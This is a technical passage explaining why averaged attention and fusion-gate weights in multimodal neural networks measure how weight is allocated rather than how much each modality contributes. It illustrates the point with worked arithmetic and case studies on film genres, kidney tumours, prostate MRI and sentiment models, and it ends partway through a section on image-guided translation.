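# Averaged attention and gate weights as measures of what each modality contributes

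## How attention and gate values become a score for each modality

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, such as a photograph and a question about it, a film's poster and its plot summary, or several types of MRI scan of the same patient. Its developers and users often want to know how much each modality mattered to a result. The network's attention weights and fusion gates seem to provide an answer. They are multipliers, usually between 0 and 1, that the network computes anew for each example and applies to pieces of information before combining them. Researchers average these multipliers into one number per modality and often report that number as the modality's contribution.

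These averages take little extra computation because the network already produces the multipliers. They are harder to interpret, because a multiplier has an effect only through what it multiplies, and each round of averaging removes some of the detail that connects the two.

### Tokens, layers and heads

Most current multimodal models build on the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer works on tokens. A text token is a word or part of a word, and an image token is usually a small patch of the image. The model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer), and passes the vectors through a series of processing stages called layers. It writes an answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

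Tokens exchange information through attention. Each layer contains several heads, eight in the original design, which carry out this exchange in parallel. For the token it is updating, a head computes a query vector; for every token it can draw on, it computes a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension, gives a raw score. The softmax function exponentiates the raw scores and divides each by their total, so that the resulting attention weights are never negative and sum to 1. The head's output for token i is then a weighted sum:

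o(i) = Σⱼ α(i, j) · v(j)

Here j runs over the available tokens, α(i, j) is the attention weight on token j, and v(j) is that token's value vector. Queries and keys determine the weight, which sets how much token j counts. The head separately computes the value vector, which carries the token's content.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrite a layer's attention output as a plain sum over heads, each with its own value and output matrices. Two heads can therefore put the same weight on the same image patch but take quite different content from it. A residual connection adds the heads' summed output to the token's existing vector. This vector, called the residual stream, is the token's starting vector plus everything earlier layers added to it.

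Labels such as "image" and "audio" don't fully identify where a token's information came from. After the first layer, a token's vector can hold information from any token it attended to, so attention to an audio position may also collect information that came in through the video. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) measures this mixing in a three-modality model that predicts brain responses. The researchers ran the model on all eight subsets of its modalities to separate the modality that supplied the information from the token positions where the final readout picked it up. The largest mixing effect was video information at audio positions, at 7.5%.

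Gates can also scale what attention heads contribute. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports, from experiments with more than 30 model variants, that performance improves consistently when a separate gate multiplies each head's output after the weighted sum. In a model with this design, a head can place most of its attention weight on the image while the gate shrinks its whole output almost to zero, and the attention weights alone don't show that this has happened.

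### Fusion gates

Some models keep a separate internal representation, or stream, for each modality or source and merge the streams at a chosen point. A fusion gate is a learned multiplier at that merger. The Gated Multimodal Unit, which Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion*, designed to predict a film's genre from its poster and plot, is a clear example with two streams:

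z = σ(W · (x(image), x(text)))

h = z ∗ h(image) + (1 − z) ∗ h(text)

The vectors x(image) and x(text) are the inputs from the two modalities, placed end to end, and W is a learned matrix. The sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The vectors h(image) and h(text) hold the features of each stream, and ∗ multiplies feature by feature, so z contains one gate value per feature. Because z depends on both modalities, a change in the plot summary can alter the gate on the poster. The text receives 1 − z, so any increase in the image's weight lowers the text's weight by the same amount. For more than two modalities, Arevalo and colleagues give each its own sigmoid gate, and the gates need not add up to 1.

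Other designs use a single number for a whole stream. *DMLDroid* (2025), a detector of Android malware, computes one sigmoid gate for each of three streams, multiplies every feature in a stream by that stream's gate and adds the results. All three gates can be near 1 at once. *Gated Multimodal Learning for Interpretable Property Energy Performance Prediction* (2026) also computes one gate per stream, for tabular, textual and spatial data about a building, but uses a softmax. Its gates sum to 1, so one can fall simply because another rose. The paper offers these weights for "modality contribution analysis". The most detailed design combines a softmax with separate values for each feature. *Semantic Context-aware Modality Fusion Transformer (SCOUT)* (Singh, Kapse and colleagues, 2026) computes a new three-way split for every generated token, every fusion head and every feature within the head.

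### From many weights to one number

Averaging is appealing because there are so many weights. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied model that answers questions about images, has 32 layers of 32 heads each, according to *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* (2026). To write 100 tokens in reply to a 600-token prompt, such a model computes more than 60 million attention weights on the prompt alone.

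To reduce them, researchers begin with the attention share: the sum of the weights that one head, in one layer, for one generated token, places on all tokens of a modality. They then average that sum:

attention share(m) = average over layers l, heads h and generated tokens t of ( Σ α(l, h, t, j) over all tokens j in modality m )

The weights for one query sum to 1, so the shares of all modalities do too, provided that every token belongs to some modality. Dividing a modality's share by its number of tokens gives the per-token attention, which can rank modalities in the opposite order. If an image of 500 tokens and a question of 25 tokens each receive a share of 0.5, the average text token gets 20 times as much attention as the average image token. *When Language Overrules* (2025) builds its Modality Dominance Index on the per-token comparison. *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*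 (2026) uses a similar ratio, with an explicit warning that it does not describe the overall distribution of attention.

The corresponding quantity for gates is the mean gate:

mean gate(m) = average over cases, generated tokens t, heads h and feature dimensions d of g(m, t, h, d)

Few papers average over every axis, and the choice is easy to miss in a results table. *Buried in Textual Debt* (2026) averages the image's share over heads and keeps a separate value for each layer. *DyCo-RL* (2026) also averages over heads, but reads only the last layer and keeps a value for each generated token; it leaves system-prompt tokens out of the text count, so its image and text figures need not sum to 1. *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026) takes the attention of the last token alone and averages it over 32 heads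 and six of the model's 36 layers. All of these could appear in a summary as "attention to the image", and none is comparable with the others. Each axis carries its own loss:

| Axis averaged over | What the average discards |
|---|---|
| Heads | Which heads drew on the modality, and so what content they took from it |
| Layers | Whether the weight fell early, or late when the streams had already mixed |
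| Generated tokens | Which words of the answer went with high or low weights |
| Feature dimensions | Which features the gate let through, and how large they were |
| Cases | Whether the weights differed between one patient, film or question and the next |

The score can also depend on the order of averaging. Averaging within each answer first weights all answers equally, whereas pooling all generated tokens gives longer answers more weight.

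Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues (2026) describe their calculation in unusual detail in *C³PO*, a benchmark for models that accept text, images, audio and video. For each generated token and each layer, they averaged the attention weights over heads, rescaled the result to sum to 1, and added up the weights at each modality's positions. They then averaged these sums over the generated tokens. They masked out the video positions because video was too large for the available memory, so their shares cover only text, audio and images. In three of the four models they could probe, text and chat-formatting tokens together received about 87% of the attention, which left 11 to 13% for audio and images.

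### Allocation, contribution and effect

A reader could take a figure such as 87% as describing how the model distributed its weights, how much the text added to the vectors the model used next, or how the answer would change if the text were different. These readings are easy to confuse, but the word "allocation" fits only the first. Attribution is a claim about how much an input contributed to a particular output, so it needs evidence about what happened after the weights were applied.

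An attention share or a mean gate directly measures allocation because it is an average of the attention or gate weights. Singh and colleagues use "allocation" in this sense when they call their mean gates "model-internal modality allocation" and decline to treat them as causal explanations.

How much a stream adds to the fused vector depends on the product of gate and feature. The gate alone does not even have a fixed unit. In a simple gated sum like DMLDroid's, a gate of 0.8 on one set of features gives exactly the same fused vector as a gate of 0.4 on features twice as large. For attention, Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, spell out what the product involves. They write v(j) for the value vector after the head's output matrix has acted on it, and define the contribution of token j to the output o(i) as

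c(i, j) = α(i, j) × ( length of v(j) ÷ length of o(i) ) × cos( o(i), v(j) )

The cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. It is negative when a token's content points away from the final output, so a token with a large attention weight can have a contribution that is near zero or negative. The contributions within one head sum to 1, as the attention weights do.

Cunningham and Cirone tested whether the extra terms matter by setting the value vectors of some tokens to zero in four language models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They ranked the tokens in different ways to choose which to remove, then measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. A good ranking should separate tokens whose removal greatly harms prediction from those whose removal barely affects it. Contribution weights did best at every removal rate, and raw attention weights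 did worst. The models were text-only, and the main test excluded attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much attention but add little to the output. The formula doesn't depend on the type of token, though, so it applies equally to image patches.

Even a correct account of the fused vector stops partway through the network. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, object to attention as an explanation on this ground: a weight describes one point in the computation, where the representations may already have absorbed other inputs, while the usual aim is to learn how relevant an input was to the final prediction. For that aim they recommend methods that follow the whole path from input to output. The simplest is an ablation:

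effect of input i = f(x) − f(x with input i set to zero)

where f(x) is the model's score for the prediction under study. The method has a known weakness, which they acknowledge. A zeroed input may look unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop because the input is strange, whatever the importance of the missing part. With several modalities the result also depends on which others are present, a difficulty that Shapley values address by averaging an input's effect over all orders in which the inputs can be added.

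The network recomputes its gates whenever the input changes, so the gate values can't predict the result of an ablation. A visual gate of 0.3, for example, does not mean that removing the images would reduce performance by roughly 30%. *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026) shows this in a model that judges sentiment from video clips. When the researchers removed the visual input, the gates on the visual stream closed and the gates on the audio stream opened. The visual gate in the intact model does not indicate how far the audio can make up for the missing images.

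*BioSync* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli, 2026) describes a small model for wearable sensors that represents heart, brain, activity and speech measurements as one token each and combines them with attention. The attention weights stayed close to uniform. Their rank correlation with the effect of removing each modality ranged from −0.32 to +0.32, so they did not reliably order the modalities by importance. They did not track the reliability of the sensors either. This may be partly because a linear branch runs parallel to the attention branch, so information can reach the output without passing through any attention weight. The result shows that attention weights can fail to match the effect of removing a modality, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens in large models, because the model has only 1,119 parameters and much of the data is synthetic.

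### What averaging removes

The loss has an exact expression. Let g be a gate and r the feature it scales, and let E stand for an average over any of the axes in the table. Then

E[gr] = E[g] · E[r] + Cov(g, r)

The left side is the average of what gets through the gate. On the right, E[g] is the mean gate and E[r] is the mean feature. The covariance Cov(g, r) is positive if the gate tends to be open where the feature is large, and negative if it tends to be open where the feature is small. A paper that reports only the mean gate gives E[g] but omits E[r] and Cov(g, r).

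A two-feature example shows the size of the problem. Suppose the gates on an image stream are 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. If the features are 0.1 and 1.0, the gated sum is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.19. If the features are 1.0 and 0.1 instead, the sum is 0.91. The mean gate is 0.5 and the mean feature is 0.55 in both cases, so calculating the sum from the means gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.55 each time. The actual sums differ from 0.55 by twice the covariance between gates and features, which is −0.18 in the first case and +0.18 in the second. In a real network, features can be negative and later layers weight them unequally, so even the gated sum is only a proxy for the stream's influence.

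The covariance matters in practice. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, in effect examined it in BERT, an early transformer for text, by comparing each attention weight with the length of the vector it multiplied across 992 Wikipedia passages. For the separator token that marks the end of a passage, the rank correlation was −0.69, so the heads tended to give it larger weights when its vector was shorter. Its average weight made it look important, although it supplied little. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06, close to zero, for ordinary words. An average weight may therefore be much more misleading for some kinds of token than for others.

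Averaging over heads hides differences in a similar way, because each head has its own value and output matrices. Imagine a layer with two heads and a yes-or-no question about an image. At full weight, the first head would turn the image's content into a push of +1 towards "yes", and the second into a push of −1. The image's effect on the answer then depends entirely on how the heads divide their attention:

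| Image share, head 1 | Image share, head 2 | Mean share | Net push towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.8 |

The mean share is the same in all three rows, but the image supports "yes" in one, "no" in another and neither in the other. Real heads differ this much in where their attention goes. *Visual Attention Drifts, but Anchors Hold* finds that attention to the image is concentrated in a small subset of LLaVA's 1,024 heads.

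Differences between cases can also cancel out in an average, as in the C³PO results. Mukherjee and colleagues compared tasks in which the modalities complement each other with tasks in which they conflict. Accuracy often differed widely between the two. For example, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 26% on complementary tasks in the benchmark's second tier and 9% on conflicting ones. Yet the average attention shares were almost the same for both kinds of task, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 in all four models. The researchers concluded that the models handle conflict somewhere downstream of attention.

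That may be right, but the similarity figure is weak support for it. When text takes nearly all the attention, changes in the other shares barely affect the cosine. Shares of 0.88, 0.06 and 0.06 for text, audio and images have a cosine similarity of 0.997 with shares of 0.82, 0.12 and 0.06, although the audio share has doubled. The paper's breakdown by tier also shows differences that offset each other in the overall average. In the lowest tier, made up largely of tasks with a still image, all four models gave audio a smaller share when the modalities conflicted. In the third tier, which combines video, audio and a still image, all four gave it a larger share. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, the difference was −0.024 in the lowest tier and +0.031 in the third.

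### When a mean would suffice

The mean is the right measure of how weight is allocated among modalities, though it should be reported with a measure of spread. The mean gate times the mean feature exactly equals a modality's average contribution to the fused vector when the covariance between gate and feature is zero. This happens when the gate or the feature is constant along the averaged axis, or when both vary but are uncorrelated. Ranking modalities by mean gate alone also requires assuming that their mean features are equal.

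The same reasoning works for attention. If every value vector in a layer, after the output matrices have acted on it, has the same length and makes the same angle with the layer's combined output, then Cunningham and Cirone's formula multiplies every attention weight by the same constant. With H heads, the attention weights sum to H and the contributions sum to 1, so the constant must be 1/H. The contributions of all image tokens then add up to the image's attention share, averaged over heads. Under these conditions, the popular score does measure how much the image contributes, at least within one layer. The BERT measurements show that actual value vectors can be far from meeting these conditions.

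One way to test whether variation in the gates between cases matters is to replace each case's gates with their average over the training set and see if the model gets worse. *Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation* (2026) did this with the same gating module in two networks, and the replacement harmed one network's performance but left the other's unchanged. If performance doesn't change, a fixed number can describe the model's gates, but measuring how much each scan contributes to the output would still require changing the scans.

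## Fusion gates in models of films, kidney tumours and prostate scans

Since at least 2017, when Arevalo and colleagues published the Gated Multimodal Unit, researchers have used gate values to judge which modality matters. Arevalo and colleagues inspected the unit's gates to see which modality had more influence, first on artificial data, where they knew the right answer, and then on real films.

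### The Gated Multimodal Unit

The unit first turns a film's poster and plot summary into two streams of features:

h(image) = tanh( W(image) · x(image) )

h(text) = tanh( W(text) · x(text) )

The gate z, which depends on both inputs, then combines the streams as h = z ∗ h(image) + (1 − z) ∗ h(text). The tanh function keeps every feature between −1 and 1. Each stream also depends on only one modality, so the plot summary cannot change h(image). Both properties make these gates easier to interpret than those of most later designs.

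In the artificial task, a hidden coin toss M decided which modality carried information about each example's class. It was the image when M was 1 and the text when M was 0, and the other input was noise. Arevalo and colleagues trained a network with a single gated unit to predict the class from 200 examples per class, without showing it M. Over 1,000 runs with different random seeds, the network beat logistic regression in 370 and tied in the rest. The correlation between the gate and M was 1, so the gate opened for whichever modality was informative.

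For the real task, Arevalo and colleagues collected MM-IMDb, a set of 25,959 films with posters, plot summaries and labels from 23 genres. They selected a subset of gates using the mutual information between gate values and the model's predictions, then averaged that subset for each test film. Among the films the model assigned to each genre, they counted how many had an average above 0.5 (more weight on the poster) and how many had 0.5 or less (more weight on the plot). The plot generally received more weight. They name Animation and Family as exceptions and say this is consistent with the scores of models that used only one modality.

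The scores support them on Animation but not on Family. These are F-scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and wrongly assigned labels:

| Genre | Plot only | Poster only | Both, with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animation | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Family | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Drama | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Film-Noir | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The mismatch on Family doesn't prove that the gates were misleading, because the poster may add something that the plot lacks, and the combined model does better than either modality alone. But if so, the single-modality scores can't be used to confirm the gate results. The counting method also loses detail, since it labels a film "textual" whether its average gate is 0.49 or 0.01. The researchers chose the gates for their link with the predictions, so the pattern may not hold for the gates they left out.

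### Redundant streams and streams of different sizes

In the artificial task, exactly one modality was informative, so a gate that opened for the wrong one passed noise to the classifier, and training pushed the gate towards M. This made a perfect correlation possible, but real data often lack such a clear division. If the poster and the plot both give a feature the value 0.7, the fused feature is 0.7z + 0.7(1 − z) = 0.7, whatever the gate. More generally, a small change in z alters h in proportion to h(image) − h(text), which is zero when the streams agree. Training then does not favour any gate value, and a mean gate of 0.9 may be left over from the network's random starting weights or from examples in which the streams differed.

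The difficulty with features of different sizes also remains when the two gates must sum to 1:

| Gate on image | Image feature | Gate on text | Text feature | Image part + text part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.44 |

The image supplies 0.32 of the fused value in both rows, although the gates give more weight to the image in one row and to the text in the other. All four features lie within the range of tanh, so the Gated Multimodal Unit's limits allow both rows.

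*When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) proves in general that, when gates multiply other learned functions, rescaling a function and its gates leaves the output unchanged as long as the scaling factors multiply to 1. The paper removes this ambiguity by requiring every gate to average 1. Gate means are then useless for ranking, because they are all equal, and only the variation around them carries information. *Interpretable Tensor Fusion* (2024) reports that, in practice, its modality relevance scores could mislead when the network produced high activation values for some modalities, so it normalises the representations.

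*Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (Rheude, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2026) builds normalisation into the gate of a system that can, for example, pick out the chest X-ray that belongs with a patient's laboratory tests and electrocardiogram. At full strength, the gate w replaces a modality's vector e with w · e + (1 − w) · n, where n is a learned neutral vector. The system then rescales the result to length 1, so the gate can't change the score merely by making a vector longer or shorter. Even so, the same value of w can mean different things for different modalities. A gate of zero replaces e with n, which changes nothing if the two already point in the same direction but has a large effect if they don't.

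The artificial task was also easy because the noise had its own distribution, so the values alone could reveal which input was noise. A gate depends only on the inputs, so it can match M perfectly only if they reveal this. A misleading film poster may look normal. Rheude and colleagues avoid this shortcut in their own benchmark by replacing a modality with the same modality from another example, so the swapped input looks normal by itself and is wrong only in combination with the others. Their gated system still retrieved the right match more often than the ungated methods they compared it with. Gates can therefore help with harder mismatches, but better retrieval does not show that an average gate measures contribution.

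Researchers began to doubt gates as measures of importance almost as soon as they started using them that way. Shim and Li (2018), in *Optimized Gated Deep Learning Architectures for Sensor Fusion*, studied an earlier design for vehicles that gives each sensor a single weight. They found cases in which the sensor with the largest weight was not the most important one for the task, and called this "inconsistency of fusion weights". They attribute it to the use of one layer to compute all the weights from the combined information of all the sensors, so a weight may not correspond to its own sensor. The same explanation applies to the Gated Multimodal Unit, because its gate depends on both inputs. Shim and Li proposed weights for groups of sensors, and report that these fell more reliably when a sensor in the group was noisy or corrupted. *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight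 Regularization and Target Learning* (2019) also describes the weights of the earlier design as unstable, and notes cases where the design did worse than networks without gates.

### Film genres again, with mixed streams

Newer models often let the modalities exchange information before the gate. Wang and Shang (2026), in *PQFA*, do this in a genre classifier for films from MM-IMDb. Two pretrained networks first turn the plot and the poster into tokens. In each of the following layers, the text tokens attend to the image tokens, and the image tokens then attend to the updated text tokens. The model pools each set of tokens into a vector of 128 features, t for the text side and i for the image side, and combines them:

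fused = g ∗ t + (1 − g) ∗ i

A gate near 1 favours the text side here, the reverse of the convention in the Gated Multimodal Unit. The paper is mainly about simulated quantum circuits, which compute some extra features from the fused vector but play no part in the gating.

The gates lean towards the image side. Averaged over the features of each film, they lie mostly below 0.5, and they are generally below 0.5 for every genre as well. A reader could easily conclude that the classifier depends more on posters than on plots. To test that dependence, Wang and Shang replaced one modality with an empty input for a growing share of the test films. The scores below are micro-F1, an F-score computed over all film and genre decisions together, on a scale of 0 to 100:

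| Share of films affected | Poster missing | Plot missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.28 | 68.28 |
| 10% | 67.75 | 65.57 |
| 50% | 66.09 | 52.42 |
| 90% | 64.19 | 36.96 |

At the highest rate, losing the plots lowers the score by 31.3 points, and losing the posters lowers it by 4.1. An empty plot may lower the score partly because it is an unusual input, but separately trained models show the same pattern, scoring 63.88 with the plot alone and 32.63 with the poster alone. The text clearly matters more to performance, even though the gates give more weight to the image side.

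Wang and Shang describe the gates as "routing weights between two cross-modal representation streams" and advise against treating them as causal measures of raw text and image importance. The order of the attention steps shows why. The image tokens take in text at every layer, so plot information could still reach the classifier through i if every gate were zero. Removing the plot, by contrast, changes t, i and the gates together. The image-side stream may receive more weight because it has taken in useful text, though the paper doesn't test this.

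The averages also hide most of the variation. Individual gate values cover a broad range, and a sizeable minority of the 128 features have mean gates above 0.5. When Wang and Shang average over the features of each film, the distribution becomes much narrower, so the films look alike even though the gates within each film differ widely.

Wang and Shang's classifier and that of Arevalo and colleagues, which used the original unit, both do better overall with plots than with posters. Yet the selected gates of Arevalo and colleagues lean towards the text, while Wang and Shang's lean towards the image. The models differ in many ways, including their encoders, so mixing may not fully explain the difference, but the direction of the gates clearly depends on more than the films.

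### A mean gate of 0.12 in a kidney tumour classifier

The kidney tumour study draws a stronger conclusion from its gates. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Radiomics—Foundation Fusion for Interpretable RCC Classification*, built a model to distinguish clear cell renal carcinoma from other kidney cancers on CT scans. It has two sources of information, both derived from the same scan. The first is radiomics, a set of 73 predefined measurements such as a tumour's shape, brightness and texture. The second is an image embedding, a vector that a pretrained network called MedVAE computes from the tumour region. A gate combines them:

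g = σ( MLP( h(radiomics) ) )

fused = g ∗ f(image) + (1 − g) ∗ h(radiomics)

The MLP is a small neural network. Only the radiomics vector enters the gate, so replacing the image embedding with noise would not change any gate value. The gate values can reflect the quality of the image embedding only to the extent that the radiomics measurements do.

Liang and colleagues average the 512 gate values for each case. The mean was 0.1227 on the internal test set and 0.1328 on an external set of 41 patients. They infer that the model works in a "radiomics-dominant regime", relying mainly on the radiomics measurements and using the image for case-by-case adjustments.

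The paper includes two kinds of single-input result that can be compared with this inference. Both use the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen clear cell tumour above a randomly chosen tumour of another type. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Test | Radiomics only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models | 74.4% | 63.2% | 82.7% |
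| One branch of the trained gated model | 52.9% | 60.4% | 82.7% |

The separate models show that radiomics alone contains more usable information than the images, but that result doesn't establish how the gated model uses the measurements. In the gated model, the radiomics branch receives about 88% of the average weight, yet it does little better than guessing when the image branch is removed. The image branch receives the other 12% and scores somewhat higher on its own.

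The test set is small. The 95% confidence interval for the separate image model runs from 46.0% to 79.9%, and the paper gives no intervals for the two single branches, so their order could easily be different in another sample. A missing branch is also an unusual input, and the paper does not specify whether the gate still scaled the branch that remained. The results therefore show only that neither branch can come close to the full model's performance by itself, not that the image dominates. Liang and colleagues draw the same conclusion from this test, writing that the classifier "did not simply rely on a single dominant input", but this is hard to reconcile with their reading of the gates.

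The image could play a large role despite a mean gate of 0.12, in at least two ways. If the image features were about seven times as large as the radiomics features, the two branches would contribute equally to the fused vector, because 0.877 is about seven times 0.123. The paper doesn't report the sizes of the features. Alternatively, a few gates could be open while most are closed. If 63 gates were at 1 and 449 at 0, the mean would be 0.123, and the image alone would determine 63 of the fused features. If the classifier gave most of its weight to those features, the image would largely decide the result.

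Liang and colleagues also shuffled each radiomics measurement between patients and recorded how far the AUC fell. Texture measurements ranked among the most important. This is good evidence that the model uses radiomics, but shuffling also changes the weights on the image, because the gate depends on the radiomics vector. Either change could lower the AUC. Liang and colleagues report no matching test with shuffled images, so the experiment can't establish whether radiomics or the images matter more.

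### Prostate scans with similar means and different gates

Two networks can also have nearly the same mean gate when their gates behave quite differently. *Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation* attaches the same gating module to two backbones, the main networks that process the combined scans. The backbones are nnU-Net, a convolutional network, and Mamba, which processes its input as a sequence. Both mark clinically significant prostate cancer on three types of MRI scan: T2-weighted images (T2W), high b-value diffusion images (HBV) and apparent diffusion coefficient maps (ADC). The researchers trained and tested the networks on 1,500 studies from a public dataset, 404 of which contained such cancer.

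A separate encoder turns each scan into a stream of features F. The module then works in two stages:

combined = α(T2W) · F(T2W) + α(HBV) · F(HBV) + α(ADC) · F(ADC)

output = s ∗ combined

The three α weights come from a softmax, so they sum to 1 for each patient. The second gate, s, has a separate value between 0 and 1 for each element of the combined features, and a final projection follows.

The researchers measured how much each α weight varied between patients in 15 trained models per backbone, covering five data splits and three random seeds. Then they replaced every patient's weights with the training-set average, without retraining, and recorded the loss of performance. Dice measures the overlap between the predicted and annotated cancer, from 0 to 1. The ranking score averages two measures of lesion detection, and specificity is the share of patients without significant cancer whom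 the model correctly clears.

| Measure | nnU-Net | Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight on T2W / HBV / ADC | 0.52 / 0.26 / 0.22 | 0.47 / 0.30 / 0.23 |
| Standard deviation across patients | 0.0033 | 0.0365 |
| Loss of Dice with mean weights | 0.000 | 0.043 |
| Loss of ranking score with mean weights | 0.001 | 0.036 |
| Loss of specificity with mean weights | −0.001 | 0.084 |

The weights varied about 11 times as much on Mamba as on nnU-Net, although their means were similar. Their standard deviation was at most 0.0047 in the nnU-Net models and at least 0.0243 in the Mamba models. Replacing the weights lowered Dice in all 15 Mamba models but changed the ranking score by less than 0.01 in every nnU-Net model.

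This is some of the clearest evidence on what average gate weights leave out, because the intervention isolates the variation between patients. For nnU-Net, the three means describe the α weights almost completely, though the feature sizes are unknown. For Mamba, the means omit something that the trained network uses.

The α weights may still have an effect despite the result on nnU-Net, because even constant weights can matter. T2W enters the sum with twice the weight of HBV, and the later layers were trained on that mixture. Setting all three weights to one third would shrink the T2W part by 36% and enlarge the ADC part by 52%. The paper reports no such test, so it does not show how much the larger fixed weight on T2W contributes.

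A network trained from the start with equal weights might do as well, because its encoders could learn to produce larger or smaller features to make up for the missing constants. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (2026) compares learned gates with fixed ones in models of text, audio and video. On the UR-FUNNY dataset, accuracy was 70.72% with learned gates, 70.32% with fixed weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and 69.42% with equal weights. Fixed unequal weights thus kept most of the learned gates' advantage over equal weights. On another dataset, MultiHuSE, the three versions differed by less than the variation between runs. Wang and Shang's film classifier, tested without the quantum features, also loses little with equal weights, scoring 66.87 with a plain average of the two streams and 67.57 with learned gates.

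The second stage of the prostate module limits the conclusions further. The study analysed only α, but s is applied afterwards and can change how much of each scan gets through. Suppose one feature comes almost entirely from T2W and another from HBV. If s is 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, the total multipliers on nnU-Net become 0.52 × 0.1 = 0.052 and 0.26 × 0.9 = 0.234, so HBV now has the larger one. The replacement test fixed α, but the network still computed s for each patient, so the fusion as a whole may still adapt to the patient, even on nnU-Net.

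The order of the mean gate weights is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes the diffusion scans, HBV and ADC, as carrying the dominant signal for significant cancer, yet T2W has the largest weight on both backbones. The researchers ran tests with missing scans to compare gated with ungated networks, but did not use them to check this order.

A network can depend on varying gates even if gating did not improve it. On nnU-Net, adding gates lowered the ranking score by an average of 0.037 across the configurations. On Mamba, a version with gates and modality dropout scored 0.672, against 0.649 for the plain network. Modality dropout randomly blanks out one scan in some training examples, which trains the network to work without it. Mamba scored 0.671 with dropout alone and 0.622 with gates alone. These last two figures rest on five models each instead of 15, so small differences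 mean little, but they suggest that dropout produced most of the gain. Dropout may also explain the results with missing scans. The gated Mamba beat the plain one by 0.070 without HBV and by 0.034 without ADC, but only the gated one had trained with dropout.

On 158 patients from another dataset, the gated nnU-Net's specificity fell to 0.004, so it flagged almost every patient without significant cancer, while the gated Mamba kept a specificity of 0.314. The plain versions scored 0.000 and 0.280, so this difference comes mainly from the backbone and would not show up in a table of mean gates.

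The researchers attribute the contrast in gate behaviour to the backbones' structure. They argue that convolutional filters can already learn a separate weighting for each type of scan, which makes the gates redundant, whereas Mamba has no such mechanism. This explanation is plausible, but the gate analysis covers only one network of each kind.

### Sentiment gates when the video is removed

The most favourable evidence comes from the sentiment model whose video gates closed and audio gates opened when the researchers removed the video. *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* adds learned tokens to a language model, with separate groups for audio, for video and for the two combined. At several layers, each group collects information from its own encoder through attention, and a gate scales every feature of what it collects:

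g = σ( W · x )

collected = W(output) · ( A ∗ g )

x is the token's current vector and A is the result of the attention. The researchers ran the removal test on clips from a Chinese dataset. The gates shifted most in the earlier fusion layers, and those that control exchange among the learned tokens barely changed. The video gates closed even though nobody had trained the gates to detect missing video, which is evidence that gate values can follow whether a modality is available.

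The shift in the audio gates is harder to explain. According to the paper's description, audio tokens can attend to the text and to one another but not to the video or combined tokens, and text tokens can't attend to the audio, video or combined tokens. Each audio gate depends only on an audio token, so removing the video should leave the audio gates unchanged. Either some information travels by a route that the description omits, or the procedure for removing the video changed something else. Until someone finds the cause, the opening of the audio gates is weak evidence that the model compensates for the missing video.

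The video shift also can't begin before the second set of gates. Until the first fusion layer, the video tokens have received text but no video, so their first set of gates can't respond to missing video.

The gates also appear to have only a modest effect on accuracy. When the researchers trained versions that kept the attention but lacked the gates on information from the encoders, accuracy at telling positive from negative sentiment fell from 84.30% to 83.98% on the Chinese dataset and from 87.79% to 87.50% on a larger English one. The gates can therefore move in a sensible direction and still account for only a small part of what the model gains from sound and video.

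## Machine translation with images: what a gate near zero shows

The kidney tumour classifier had a mean gate of 0.12, which suggests that the image played a minor role but doesn't establish it. Some translation models have mean gates so close to zero that this doubt disappears. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Good for Misconceived Reasons*, reported such gates in small models that translate a photograph's caption and take the photograph as a second input. Earlier researchers had found that some models of this kind translate about as well with an unrelated image as with the right one. Wu and colleagues wanted a model whose gates would show directly how much it used the image.

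### Gates of almost exactly zero

A text encoder turns the caption into H(text), a matrix with 128 features for each token. ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, summarises the whole photograph in a single vector, which the model projects to 128 features as Embed(image). The model then computes

Λ = σ( W · Embed(image) + U · H(text) )

H = H(text) + Λ · Embed(image)

Λ contains one gate for every token and feature, and each gate multiplies the corresponding image feature. The decoder generates the translation from H. The text keeps its full weight whatever the gate's value, unlike in the Gated Multimodal Unit, where text is weighted by 1 − z. The text encoder does not receive the photograph as input, so the image can affect the translation only through the product Λ · Embed(image).

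A second model receives only the caption and retrieves the five best-matching images. It takes the largest value of each feature across the five images and passes the result through the same kind of gate.

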